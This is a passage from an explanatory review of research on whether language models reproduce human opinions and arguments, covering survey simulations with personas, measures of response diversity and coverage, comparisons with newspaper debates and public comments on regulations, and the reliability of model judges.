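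In 2024 Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison beyond the United States with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' answers were closer to Western values and varied less than people's, and that persona prompts often brought out stereotypes. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) reports that Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, found that simulated answers could come close to survey averages while varying too little, and that the link between a trait and an opinion sometimes had the wrong sign.

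### The answer depends on how researchers ask for it

Santurkar and colleagues read the probabilities that a model assigns to the option letters. Counting the model's answers over repeated runs, or asking it to state percentages, can give quite different results.

Liu and colleagues compared models' option probabilities with their stated percentages on the World Values Survey, using three open models and persona prompts for each country. On a scale of similarity to people's answers like OpinionQA's, stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and option probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. The single most likely answer was about equally close to people's under both methods, so stated percentages scored higher because they better matched the spread of people's answers. On a measure of evenness that is 1 when all options are equally common, people averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and option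 probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

The two methods also gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. A team could validate a model on its stated percentages, then deploy it as a simulated respondent and get answers that the validation never covered. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two sets of shares. Across six models and three datasets, it raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the total variation distance from real opinion from 0.29 to 0.34. That trade makes sense for someone building a simulated town out of single answers, but not for a pollster who only wants the percentages.

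Counting answers from personas can produce errors that averages hide. Perhaps one American in five visits an emergency room in a given year, so "no" is the likelier answer for almost any persona. A model that gives each persona its likeliest answer therefore produces a population in which nobody has been. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found this with two of five models, although 22% of real respondents reported a visit. The study used panels of up to 500 personas and questions that let people tick several options. In the main analysis, which covered two American questions and one German one, 66 of the 128 options were not ticked by any persona, counting each option once per model. With two of three models, nobody in the German panel named immigration as a leading issue, although 23% of Germans did.

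When Doudkin asked the same personas for the probability of each option, every option got a share above zero, which is nearly guaranteed because only one persona has to give it a probability above zero. On both American questions, the shares were also closer to the real ones than those from ticked boxes. On the German question, which allowed two choices, the probabilities from two models added up to more than six issues per person, and they were more accurate than the ticked boxes only after Doudkin scaled them down.

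The most awkward result for silicon sampling came from a prompt with no personas in it. Doudkin simply asked each model what share of the population would tick each option. The average error was 6.3 percentage points, against 12.4 for the personas' ticked boxes, and the direct question won in all nine comparisons. The personas' probabilities, scaled where necessary, averaged 5.3. If a model can produce a country's totals without simulating anyone, then matching the totals is no evidence that it has simulated people. (Doudkin's company sells synthetic panels, and the paper discloses this. The finding cuts against the way such products are usually validated.)

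### Groups that are too uniform and too far apart

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, with 14 traits in each persona prompt and 30 simulated copies of each person. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are ever justifiable. The model's averages were off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. But the standard deviation of its answers was only 23% to 24% of the human one.

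On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For example, all of them answered that benefits fraud is never justifiable, while real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 on the ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.2. The model came closest to the real spread of answers on homosexuality, where it kept about two-thirds of it. Lam and colleagues also compared asking questions in small batches with putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt. The single prompt cost half as much and was no less accurate.

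Other researchers describe what looks like the opposite problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten American attitude questions and sixteen value questions asked in 63 countries. They measured the share of the variation in answers that group membership accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

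Political views account for about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models caricature groups, and contrast this with the common worry that models blur the differences between them.

Flattening, meaning too little variety within each group, would produce figures like these on its own. Suppose two political camps of equal size average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 3 within each camp. The variance between camps is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so the camps account for 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variation. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but shrinks the standard deviation within each camp to 0.72, 24% of its real size, the camps account for 1/(1 + 0.52), or 66%.

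Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because it would not usually change which group ranks highest. Chen and colleagues tested whether a marketing or policy team could use the simulated answers to find the group most in favour of something. The models identified the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases and made the gaps between groups two to four times too wide. The larger models exaggerated the gaps at least as much as the smallest one.

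Models sometimes reproduce stereotypes that survey data contradict. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults under 35 report more loneliness than those over 64. Li, Rettinger and Beyer asked three models to answer a three-question loneliness scale as members of each age group. Mistral Small 4 portrayed older people as lonelier in three of the four countries under every wording of the prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. In France, survey respondents averaged 5.1 in the younger group and 4.1 in the older group on a scale from 3 to 9, while Mistral's answers averaged 5.1 and 6.0.

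DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the age gap right in every country. Its estimate of the gap's size in France was also almost exactly right, but only because it underestimated both groups by about the same amount. Asking Mistral and Terra directly for a group's distribution gave a more accurate age gap in every country. Terra's direct estimate of the French gap was −0.95, and the real gap was −1.00.

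Doudkin's subgroup tests suggest that models often rank groups roughly correctly by how likely they are to give an answer, but get the percentages wrong. Across thirty narrow American subgroups, each defined by traits such as sex, age band, region and level of education, the personas' probabilities had median correlations with real answers of 0.79 and 0.86 for the two models tested. Doudkin chose subgroups that differed widely, which inflates these correlations. The personas' average error was larger than the error from using the national results for every subgroup. Correcting the percentage for each answer option with real data from ten of the subgroups brought the error on the other twenty below that of the national results. Personas might therefore be useful to a pollster who already has some real answers, though the exercise was exploratory and left out the regression methods that survey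 statisticians would normally use.

Predicting individual people's answers is even harder. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

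Ku and colleagues gave models much more information. For each respondent in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, the prompt included 28 of the person's own answers and the national results, and the model predicted 14 other answers. Qwen3.5, the best of three models, was right 52% of the time, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer and 47% for a statistical model that used only demographics. A random forest, a standard prediction method, reached 58% after training on about 960 other respondents. The gap between the language models and the random forest was largest on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, where the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%.

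The random forest also varied less than people do, keeping 72% of the real standard deviation, which was less than two of the three language models kept. Predicting individuals well means losing some variety. If 70% of people with a given profile oppose a law, a program that always answers "oppose" is right 70% of the time, while one that draws its answers in the real proportions is right only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. So a simulation with realistic variety has to be worse at predicting individuals, and no single setting of a model is best for both. This tradeoff accounts for some of the narrowness in these studies, but not for that of models that also predict individuals badly, such as GPT-5.4 in Singapore, where only about 40% of the simulated answers matched those of the person behind the persona.

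### Right totals, wrong people

Even if a model's totals matched a survey's on every question, its simulated respondents could hold combinations of views that no real respondent holds. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether they support stricter gun laws and whether they support legal abortion, and 50 answer yes to both while the other 50 answer no to both. A program that flips a coin for each answer would get about 50 yeses on each question, matching both totals. But about 25 of its 100 respondents would support only stricter gun laws and about 25 only legal abortion, and none of the real people holds either combination. With ten such questions, where half the people answer yes to all and half answer no to all, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers occur among real people, so about 99.8% of the program's respondents would match nobody in the survey.

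Checking the questions in pairs doesn't fully solve this. For example, a population might consist of four equal groups who answer three questions yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes and no-no-no. Half the people say yes to each question, and for any two questions all four combinations of answers are equally common. Simulated respondents who answered by coin flip would match the population on each question and each pair of questions. But half of them would say yes to exactly one question or to all three, which nobody in the population does.

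Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, turned this into a measurement, the respondent coverage gap. They picked a demographic group, such as women in their thirties, and had a model generate 100 members of it, who each answered 100 survey questions one at a time. For each real person in the group they found the generated respondent whose full set of answers was most similar, and recorded how different the two sets were. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the model covers worst without depending on a few oddities. Then they divided it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

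$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{people}\to\text{generated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{people}\to\text{people}}}$$

A value of 1 means the generated respondents stand in for people as well as a second sample of people would. The table gives averages over hundreds of demographic groups in the American part of the World Values Survey and in the 2024 American National Election Studies. Three of the rows are for statistical programs without a language model.

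| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Program that matches totals and how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Program that mixes two types of person | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Program that draws each answer separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, after correcting their totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
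| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than the program that draws each answer separately, a more careful version of the coin flips. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the programs to the same people they were trying to cover, and they present the programs as reference points rather than competing methods. The corrected figures are more informative. Once the totals on every question were right, the models beat the separate draws, so a single persona's answers are consistent with one another to some extent. The models still did worse than the program that also matches pairs.

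More respondents and better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 10,000 generated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models still scored 1.09 to 1.13, while the separate draws fell to 1.00. On the election survey, the larger GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as the separate draws or very slightly better. Every model did better on both surveys when the prompt included all of a persona's earlier answers instead of up to three. Even with these changes, no model beat the program that matches pairs.

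Models fail to represent people in different ways, which can be told apart by reversing the measurement and taking the distance from each generated respondent to the nearest real person. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.72 on this reversed measure, which means its respondents clustered around typical people and left out less typical ones. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.21, which means many of its respondents had combinations of answers unlike any real person's.

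Williams and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to different survey questions rise and fall together across groups as people's answers do. They used World Values Survey questions and averaged the answers within each of ten groups, among them Germans, women and conservatives. Two random halves of the human data agree almost perfectly on these patterns (a correlation of 0.999). Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, reached 0.16 with persona prompts. A version fine-tuned on what members of each group had written on Reddit reached 0.09, although it came closer to most groups' answers on individual questions.

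Those scores are worse than they look, because they depend only on group averages. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling answers at random among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged, even though it destroys every individual's set of views. Their program that draws each answer separately scored 0.994. Phi-3 therefore failed a test that shuffled human answers would pass, because it misrepresents which groups lean which way. It is a small model, and a newer one might do better.

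### Building a country out of groups

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to recover the missing variety without training a model on survey results. Given a question and a country, a language model picks the traits that matter for that question. Age and gender are always included, and the model can add education, religion or ethnicity. The method lists every combination of these traits and estimates its size from public statistics. If 20% of a country is over 65, half is female and 30% is Catholic, Catholic women over 65 make up 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. This assumes that the traits are unrelated, which they usually aren't, so the language model removes implausible combinations.

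Next, the model writes a persona for each remaining group and several perspectives that members of the group might hold on the question. The method puts each perspective in a prompt with the survey question, reads the model's probabilities for the answer options, and averages them within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this method with four open models on 28,763 question–country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They compared it mainly with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of several models, each fine-tuned on the writing of a different community. On the full set, the average Jensen–Shannon distance from real opinion fell from 0.33–0.36 to 0.27–0.29. Across the full set and a subset of health and environment questions, the reductions ranged from 8.4% to 26.4%. For scale, predicting a 90/10 split for a country that splits 60/40 gives a distance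 of 0.25 or 0.30, depending on the base of the logarithm. The method is an improvement, but its typical error is still large.

Most of the gain on the full set came from writing several perspectives for each group. With only one perspective per group, the distance for one of the models rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on the countries with individual survey records available. The error for separate demographic groups also rose, from 0.27 to 0.38, so cancelling errors do not fully explain the better national figures. This fits the evidence from Singapore, since treating a group as a single voice loses most of its variety.

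Oddly, giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. Wu and colleagues found that the model made larger errors on the bigger groups, particularly in poorer countries, so weighting by size increased the overall error. Polls are not designed with equal weights for every group, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as a general rule. The method also depends on what the model has learned about how, for example, an older Catholic woman might think, including stereotypes. Because its output is a set of percentages with no respondents behind them, it does not reduce the coverage gap.

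### What a ticked box leaves out

Surveys are imperfect references. In France the loneliness gap between young and old was 1.00 points in a sample recruited by random dialling and 0.52 in one drawn from online panels, and a model can't match both. Survey results are also public, so a model may have been trained on the tables that researchers use to test it. Doudkin therefore calculated previously unpublished results for three American subgroups. On these, neither the personas nor the direct question did better than using the national figures.

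Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of how an assistant answers open questions. A model that picks "oppose" 40% of the time in a survey may give everyone the same balanced essay in conversation, or refuse to take a side.

Most importantly, these surveys record what people chose but not why. A single question on England's opt-out law, for example, would have grouped together all the health service staff who opposed it, whatever their reasons.

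## Comparisons with arguments people have written

To check whether a model gives the reasons that people give, researchers have compared its arguments with newspaper debates, public comments on proposed regulations, and open-ended answers from paid participants. Usually a language model acting as judge splits each text into separate points and decides which of the tested model's points match people's. This method is more error-prone than counting survey answers, but it can reveal when a model takes each side about as often as people do while giving far fewer reasons, which a survey would miss.

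### Five models, one argument

For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 195 debates from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ran until 2018. In each debate, several invited writers answered the same question, and the 1,039 essays have a median length of 352 words. They also collected 448 replies, with a median length of 1,150 words, from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models were writing years after most of the people.

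In the first test, the models received only the question. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay and rated how far each pair of arguments overlapped. An argument is unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. A group of nine writers offers more chances of a match than a group of five, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share that would be unique if every group were cut to the same size. If a group made $n$ arguments on a question and one of them overlaps with $d$ of the others, its chance of being unique in a random sample of $m$ arguments that includes it is

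$$p = \frac{\binom{n-1-d}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

The group's rate is the average of $p$ over all its arguments. Suppose two of nine people make the same argument and the other seven each make their own. In a sample of five, the seven different arguments are always unique, and each of the two matching ones has a 35/70, or one half, chance of being unique. The rate is (7 + 2 × 0.5)/9, or 0.89. If five models all make the same argument, the rate is 0.

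In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine writers argued much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, and the futility of trying to control life's mess in the suburbs.

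The 3.4% figure comes from comparing one representative argument from each model, so it measures how much models from different companies converge, not how varied any one model's arguments are. Someone who asks a second assistant for another opinion will usually get the same one.

The human figure is harder to interpret. An editor tries to invite five debaters who will say different things, whereas each model wrote without knowing what the others would say. Five newspaper readers chosen at random might well agree more than these writers did. Memorisation is less of a worry, because the gap persisted in the six most recent *Boston Review* forums (84.0% against 35.6%), at least some of which appeared too late for three of the models to have trained on them.

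In the second, fairer test, each model had to write as many essays as there were human writers, all at once, and vary the claims as widely as possible. The share of unique arguments within a model's set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini, compared with 62% for people. So models can produce variety on request, but much of it differed from what people had produced. A typical model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct arguments the writers had made. Validity, the share of a model's arguments that at least one writer had also made, was 48% to 60%, compared with 77% when the models simply answered the question.

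All five models together covered 73.9% of the writers' arguments. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but 67.8% of those that only one had made. In the *Boston Review* forums, pooling the models gave 63.1% coverage but only 27.6% validity.

These validity figures are probably too low, because a newspaper debate had only about five writers on average, too few to make every reasonable argument. In a debate on whether restaurants should keep salt shakers on the table, three models argued for removing them to reduce sodium intake. None of the six writers made that argument, but plenty of people surely agree with it. The arguments that models missed are more informative. In a debate on Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, one writer argued that the industry lobbies for work visas that displace American workers, and another that its lack of demographic diversity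 makes it overlook many citizens' needs. No model made either argument, even when asked for variety.

A survey would have caught none of this. Of the 195 newspaper debates, 97 asked a question with two clear sides, and 49.7% of the human essays on them supported the proposition. The models supported it in 56.1% of their essays in the first test and 49.6% in the second. By a pollster's standard the second set is almost perfect, yet a typical model had still left out about half of the writers' main arguments. The models also took sides less firmly, with 66.4% of the second set strongly for or against, compared with 76.1% of people's essays. (That last gap is less certain, because the judge's five-point stance labels agreed with a human's on only 14 of 20 essays.)

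### The same position with fewer reasons

Models might agree on a position but support it in different ways. To find out, Kim and colleagues compared the supporting points in 16 newspaper debates in which at least three writers and all five models had made the same main argument.

Their third test resembles what a debater or ghostwriter asks for. Each model received an anonymised sketch of one human writer, with the writer's main argument, a short biography and the tone of the essay, and wrote the essay from that person's perspective. The table gives the share of supporting points that were unique. The first column of figures counts two points as a match if they overlap substantially, and the second only if they are equivalent.

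| Essays compared with one another | Unique, if substantial overlap counts as a match | Unique, if only equivalent points match |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Models asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| One model, given sketches of different writers | 18.4% | 72.7% |
| Five models, given only the question | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, given a sketch of the same writer | 6.8% | 56.4% |

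People's arguments are more than four times as varied as the unaided models' under the looser matching rule, and about one and a half times as varied under the stricter one. The order of the rows is the same under both rules.

The sketches of each writer's position, background and tone also did little to help the models find the writer's own reasons. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between people's supporting points and a set of model essays by averaging the share of people's points that the models made and the share of the models' points that people made. The overlap was 43.8% when the models had only the question and 42.9% when they had the sketches. Under the stricter rule, it rose from 9.7% to 12.8%. A human ghostwriter might not have done much better with the same sketch, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

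People tended to support their arguments with concrete points, citing Hurricane Sandy or the proportion of federal prisoners serving time for drug offences. The models more often made general points that can serve either side, such as that cybersecurity failures harm people beyond the company responsible, or that crime laboratories should be independent of the police. In 26 debates, essays by models on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting points, compared with 6.5% for people. Under the stricter rule both figures fall below 1%, so the models reused similar ideas for both sides but rarely made the same claim.

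Kim and colleagues also found some evidence of why models converge. In theory, training on ratings amplifies whatever most raters prefer. They gave the essays to six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six favoured essays whose main argument someone else had also made over essays whose main argument no one else had made. Among the human essays, one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, preferred the shared argument in 74.7% of debates. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, both reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate.

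A developer who trained an assistant on these scores would push it towards common arguments. But this doesn't prove that ratings caused the convergence in the five models, whose developers may use different reward models. Common arguments may also be common because they are better. Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, and warn against assuming that a distinctive argument is a good one. A judge scoring argument quality also preferred shared arguments, though in a smaller majority of debates (62%).

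### Comments on proposed regulations

People who comment on a proposed regulation often have more to lose from being ignored than newspaper contributors do. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) links 42.3 million such comments from 2016 to 2026 to the provisions they discuss. In a sample of comments on provisions that agencies later modified, about 11% contained wording that the agencies took directly into the final rule. For provisions that agencies added after the comment period, the figure was 26%.

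The researchers used this collection to build DOCKETBench, a test made of 558 dockets, each the file for one regulation. The comments in these dockets contain 43,371 distinct claims. Five models read the proposed provisions and wrote claims that the public was likely to submit. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A model judge compared each generated claim with the three most similar real claims in the same docket and labelled each pair as the same point, a related point, a different point or an opposing one.

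Without further help, 18% to 30% of a model's claims made the same point as a claim in a real public comment. The models did far better on framing, such as appealing to what a law intended, and on style, such as citing market trends. In these two areas, 65% to 82% of what they produced matched something in real comments.

The measure exaggerates this contrast. Framings are broad categories, and the judge compared each of the model's framings with all of the docket's framings, which numbered only about 25 after grouping. Claims are much more specific, and each had only three chances to match. The headline results also don't include the share of one real commenter's claims that other commenters also make, so it is unclear how far 18% to 30% falls below a realistic ceiling.

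Most of the models' remaining claims were on the same topic as a real comment but made a point that no commenter had made. The mix of claims also differed from people's. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 85.9% asked the agency to modify a provision, compared with 43.8% of people's, and only 5.1% opposed a provision, compared with 30.4% of people's. Procedural complaints, such as that a provision was unclear, made up 60.3% of the model's claims and 15.7% of people's, while appeals to values made up 4.5% and 26.6%. An official who read only the model's comments would conclude that the public mainly wanted clearer drafting, and would underestimate how many people's claims opposed the provisions.

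Spangher and colleagues also measured which groups the models' claims agreed with. Among pairs in which the model's claim and the real claim made either the same point or opposing points, they calculated the share that made the same point. For GPT-4o mini, this agreement was 68% with state and local governments and 38% with labor unions. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 47% and 26%. The gap was smallest for GPT-5, whose claims agreed most with industry (68%) and least with unions (61%). The researchers ran each model with and without persona prompts, and agreement was lowest with unions in eight of the ten runs.

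The evidence that this reflects a bias against unions is weak. Real commenters side with unions less often too. In a similar test on people's claims from other dockets at the same agency, commenters agreed with 14% of union claims and 23% to 36% of other groups' claims. The paper's main text says that the models disagreed with unions even more than people did, but its appendix concludes that the models were no more opposed to unions than other commenters were. Subject matter also explains roughly half of the gap, because about three quarters of union claims concern safety, where the models' agreement with commenters was generally low.

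The models also did not omit unions' points more often than other groups'. Within each docket, each group's share of the real claims that a model reproduced roughly matched its share of all the real claims. Averaged over the ten runs, no group was more than about 4% above or below its expected share.

In the persona runs, each model wrote separately as an industry group, a labor union, an advocacy organisation, an expert body, a government agency, a law firm and an individual citizen, and the researchers pooled the results. The table shows validity and coverage for four of the models.

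| Model | Model's claims that people also made | Same, with personas | People's claims that the model also made | Same, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 21.0% | 27.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 19.8% | 40.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Coverage rose a lot, but the three OpenAI models wrote more than three times as many claims with personas as without, and a longer list naturally covers more. Validity hardly moved. (Llama-3.3-70B is an exception to the first point, since it wrote about half as many claims and still covered more.)

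The personas also failed to reproduce the claims of the groups they named. Claims written in a persona matched claims from the corresponding real group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, and claims from other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. The personas did change which side the models took. GPT-5 agreed with union claims 76% of the time when writing as a government agency and 51% of the time when writing as an individual citizen. Persona prompts moved the models' stance much more than their arguments, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a union would say.

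In the survey studies, persona prompts usually moved answers at least modestly towards the named group. Spangher and colleagues suggest that regulations are harder because their language resembles what lawyers and officials write, which pulls a model towards those groups' concerns whatever the persona. They did not test this explanation, but they did find that information could help more than instructions. Giving GPT-5 three pieces of evidence from comments on other regulations raised the share of its claims that matched real ones from 18.1% to 24.7%. For GPT-5 mini, the share rose only from 19.6% to 21.2%.

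### Answering as a member of a group

Wang and colleagues argue that personas reproduce outsiders' ideas of a group. To test this, they recruited 3,200 participants in the United States on Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as Black women. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered each question 100 times for each identity. One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society today, some asked for views on political issues such as immigration, and others asked whether a message was toxic or how to reword a text more positively.

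The researchers then checked whether the models' responses were closer to the members' own responses or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, some based on shared words, some on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and some on where each response fell on a five-point scale. Across four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America and 48 on the two political questions combined. The table shows in how many of these comparisons the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

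| Identity | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to the outsiders in 26 comparisons for women and 27 for Generation Z. There was no such effect on the toxicity and rewording tasks, probably because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Misportrayal is therefore a problem only for some groups on some questions, but it still makes the models poor replacements for human participants.

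Flattening was far more consistent. On nearly every measure and for nearly every group, the models' responses varied less than those of the group's members. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns. Participants gave more complicated accounts; one, for example, identifies as transmasculine and uses both "he" and "they".

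Two simple remedies worked only partly. Raising the temperature above 1 made GPT-4 produce nonsense before its responses became as varied as people's on most measures. Replacing "a Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the responses closer to what Black participants wrote, but names helped much less with White personas.

These measures show whether texts are similar, which is a rough guide to whether they give the same reasons. An embedding may place two responses far apart even when they make the same point in different words. The ratings on the five-point scale also came from different raters, since participants rated their own responses and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. The models date from 2023, and two of them are small. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues) found uneven errors in a different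 task, in which 193 people and five open models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively. This is evidence about stereotypes rather than arguments, but it suggests that the errors are worse for groups that already face prejudice.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

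The simplest way to avoid matching texts is to show people a response and ask whether it represents their view. The American study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this to measure the share of views that a response covers. After adjustment for differences between questions, its eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 first. In an earlier pilot with 100 participants and 30 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest and Google's Gemma 3 27B lowest. The ranking means little, because the leader changed between the two studies and only 0.06 separated the best model from the worst in the larger one. The finding that every model scored far below 1 is more reliable.

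This method doesn't leave the decision to a model judge, and it relies on members of the public instead of professional writers. But a single rating can't distinguish agreement with a response's stance from agreement with its reasons. Someone who opposes an opt-out organ donation law because it turns a gift into an obligation might give 4 out of 5 to a response that opposes the law because of its cost. The researchers would then count that person's view as covered, though the response didn't include their reason.

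*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead measures approval. It groups people by their position on an issue and looks for responses that opposing sides both approve of. It notes that a response may favour neither party and still fail this test. For example, a refusal to discuss abortion is not slanted, but it may please nobody. People can also approve of a response as fair even though it mostly sets out views they reject, so high approval from both sides does not prove that the response states either side's reasons well.

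### Who supplies the views, and who decides what matches

Wu and Bodhwani advise anyone who uses a set of reference views to ask who supplied and validated them, and what rule is used to decide whether two views are the same. Most of the studies above rely on model judges for that decision.

Kim and colleagues used a judge to decide whether two main arguments substantially overlap. On 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other (90%). The judge was much worse at labelling the role of each paragraph in an essay, where it matched the agreed human labels only 51% of the time. The study's finding that models move from support to proposals more quickly than people do is therefore much less reliable than its findings about arguments.

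The checks on the DOCKETBench judge are less reassuring. In a blind check of 52 pairs, a person agreed with it on 87%. But four other models, judging a larger sample, confirmed only 18% to 33% of its "opposing" labels and called most of the others merely related. The benchmark's agreement percentages all depend on that label. Two further judges reproduced the low agreement with unions but not the ranking of the models, which Spangher and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret.

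Models also make mistakes when tested directly on telling views apart, which is another reason for caution. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 opinions for and against 100 claims from the debating site Kialo and used GPT-4o to expand each opinion into five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. Models then had to count the distinct opinions in a mixed passage, match arguments to opinions, and work out which side a passage favoured overall. They tended to count too many opinions and to misread concessions, such as when a writer grants that Marvel tells better team stories before arguing that DC has better characters.

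A judge that counts new wording as a new opinion would overstate variety. If people's wording varies more than models' wording, this error might make the gap in variety between them look larger than it is. The human check of the *Argument Collapse* judge makes a large error of this kind unlikely for main arguments, but other studies need similar checks.

People did not write all of the reference views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train models to cover more views and score them against what they call human reference perspectives, which a model wrote and people then reviewed. A model could therefore score well partly by resembling another model. The DOCKET comments may also contain some model writing, since citizens have begun to use language models to help draft them. If so, the match between models and recent commenters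 somewhat overstates how closely models resemble people.

Human-written reference texts seldom came from typical members of the public. Room for Debate published invited contributors, and opinion writers are expected to find unusual angles, so a model that misses an argument only one contributor made may miss very little of what the public thinks. Commenters on regulations are self-selected. In the full DOCKET collection, individuals submitted about 7.7 million comments and labor unions about 5,500, and the researchers classed about 30% of comments as written by specialists. Participants recruited through Prolific are closer to ordinary citizens, but they write briefly, for pay, about questions they did not choose.

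*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes estimating the range of human responses from a sample of free text, without a fixed list of views or groups, and checking which parts of that range a model's outputs reach. Researchers then don't have to choose the views or groups, but the result still can't be broader than the sample.

Nearly all of this evidence is in English and comes from American publications, agencies or volunteers. Models' survey answers tend to match opinion in Western countries better than opinion elsewhere, so their arguments may well differ more from those of people outside the West, but we can't tell from these studies by how much. One easy test would be to ask a model why English health service staff oppose the opt-out organ donation law, and compare its reasons with the twelve sub-themes that Clark and colleagues found in the staff's own comments.

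## Experiments that assign a stance by prompt

In the DOCKETBench tests, persona prompts changed the side models took far more than the arguments they gave. To study the change of side by itself, other researchers instruct a model to hold a political position, give it a questionnaire and measure how far its answers shift. They do not compare the answers with any real group's, so these experiments measure stance control, which debate tuning is supposed to improve.

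### An audit of seven commercial models

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, a 70-item questionnaire in the tradition of online political quizzes. Each model's answers place it between 0 and 100 on four axes: economic (left or market), diplomatic (world or nation), government (liberty or authority) and society (progress or tradition).

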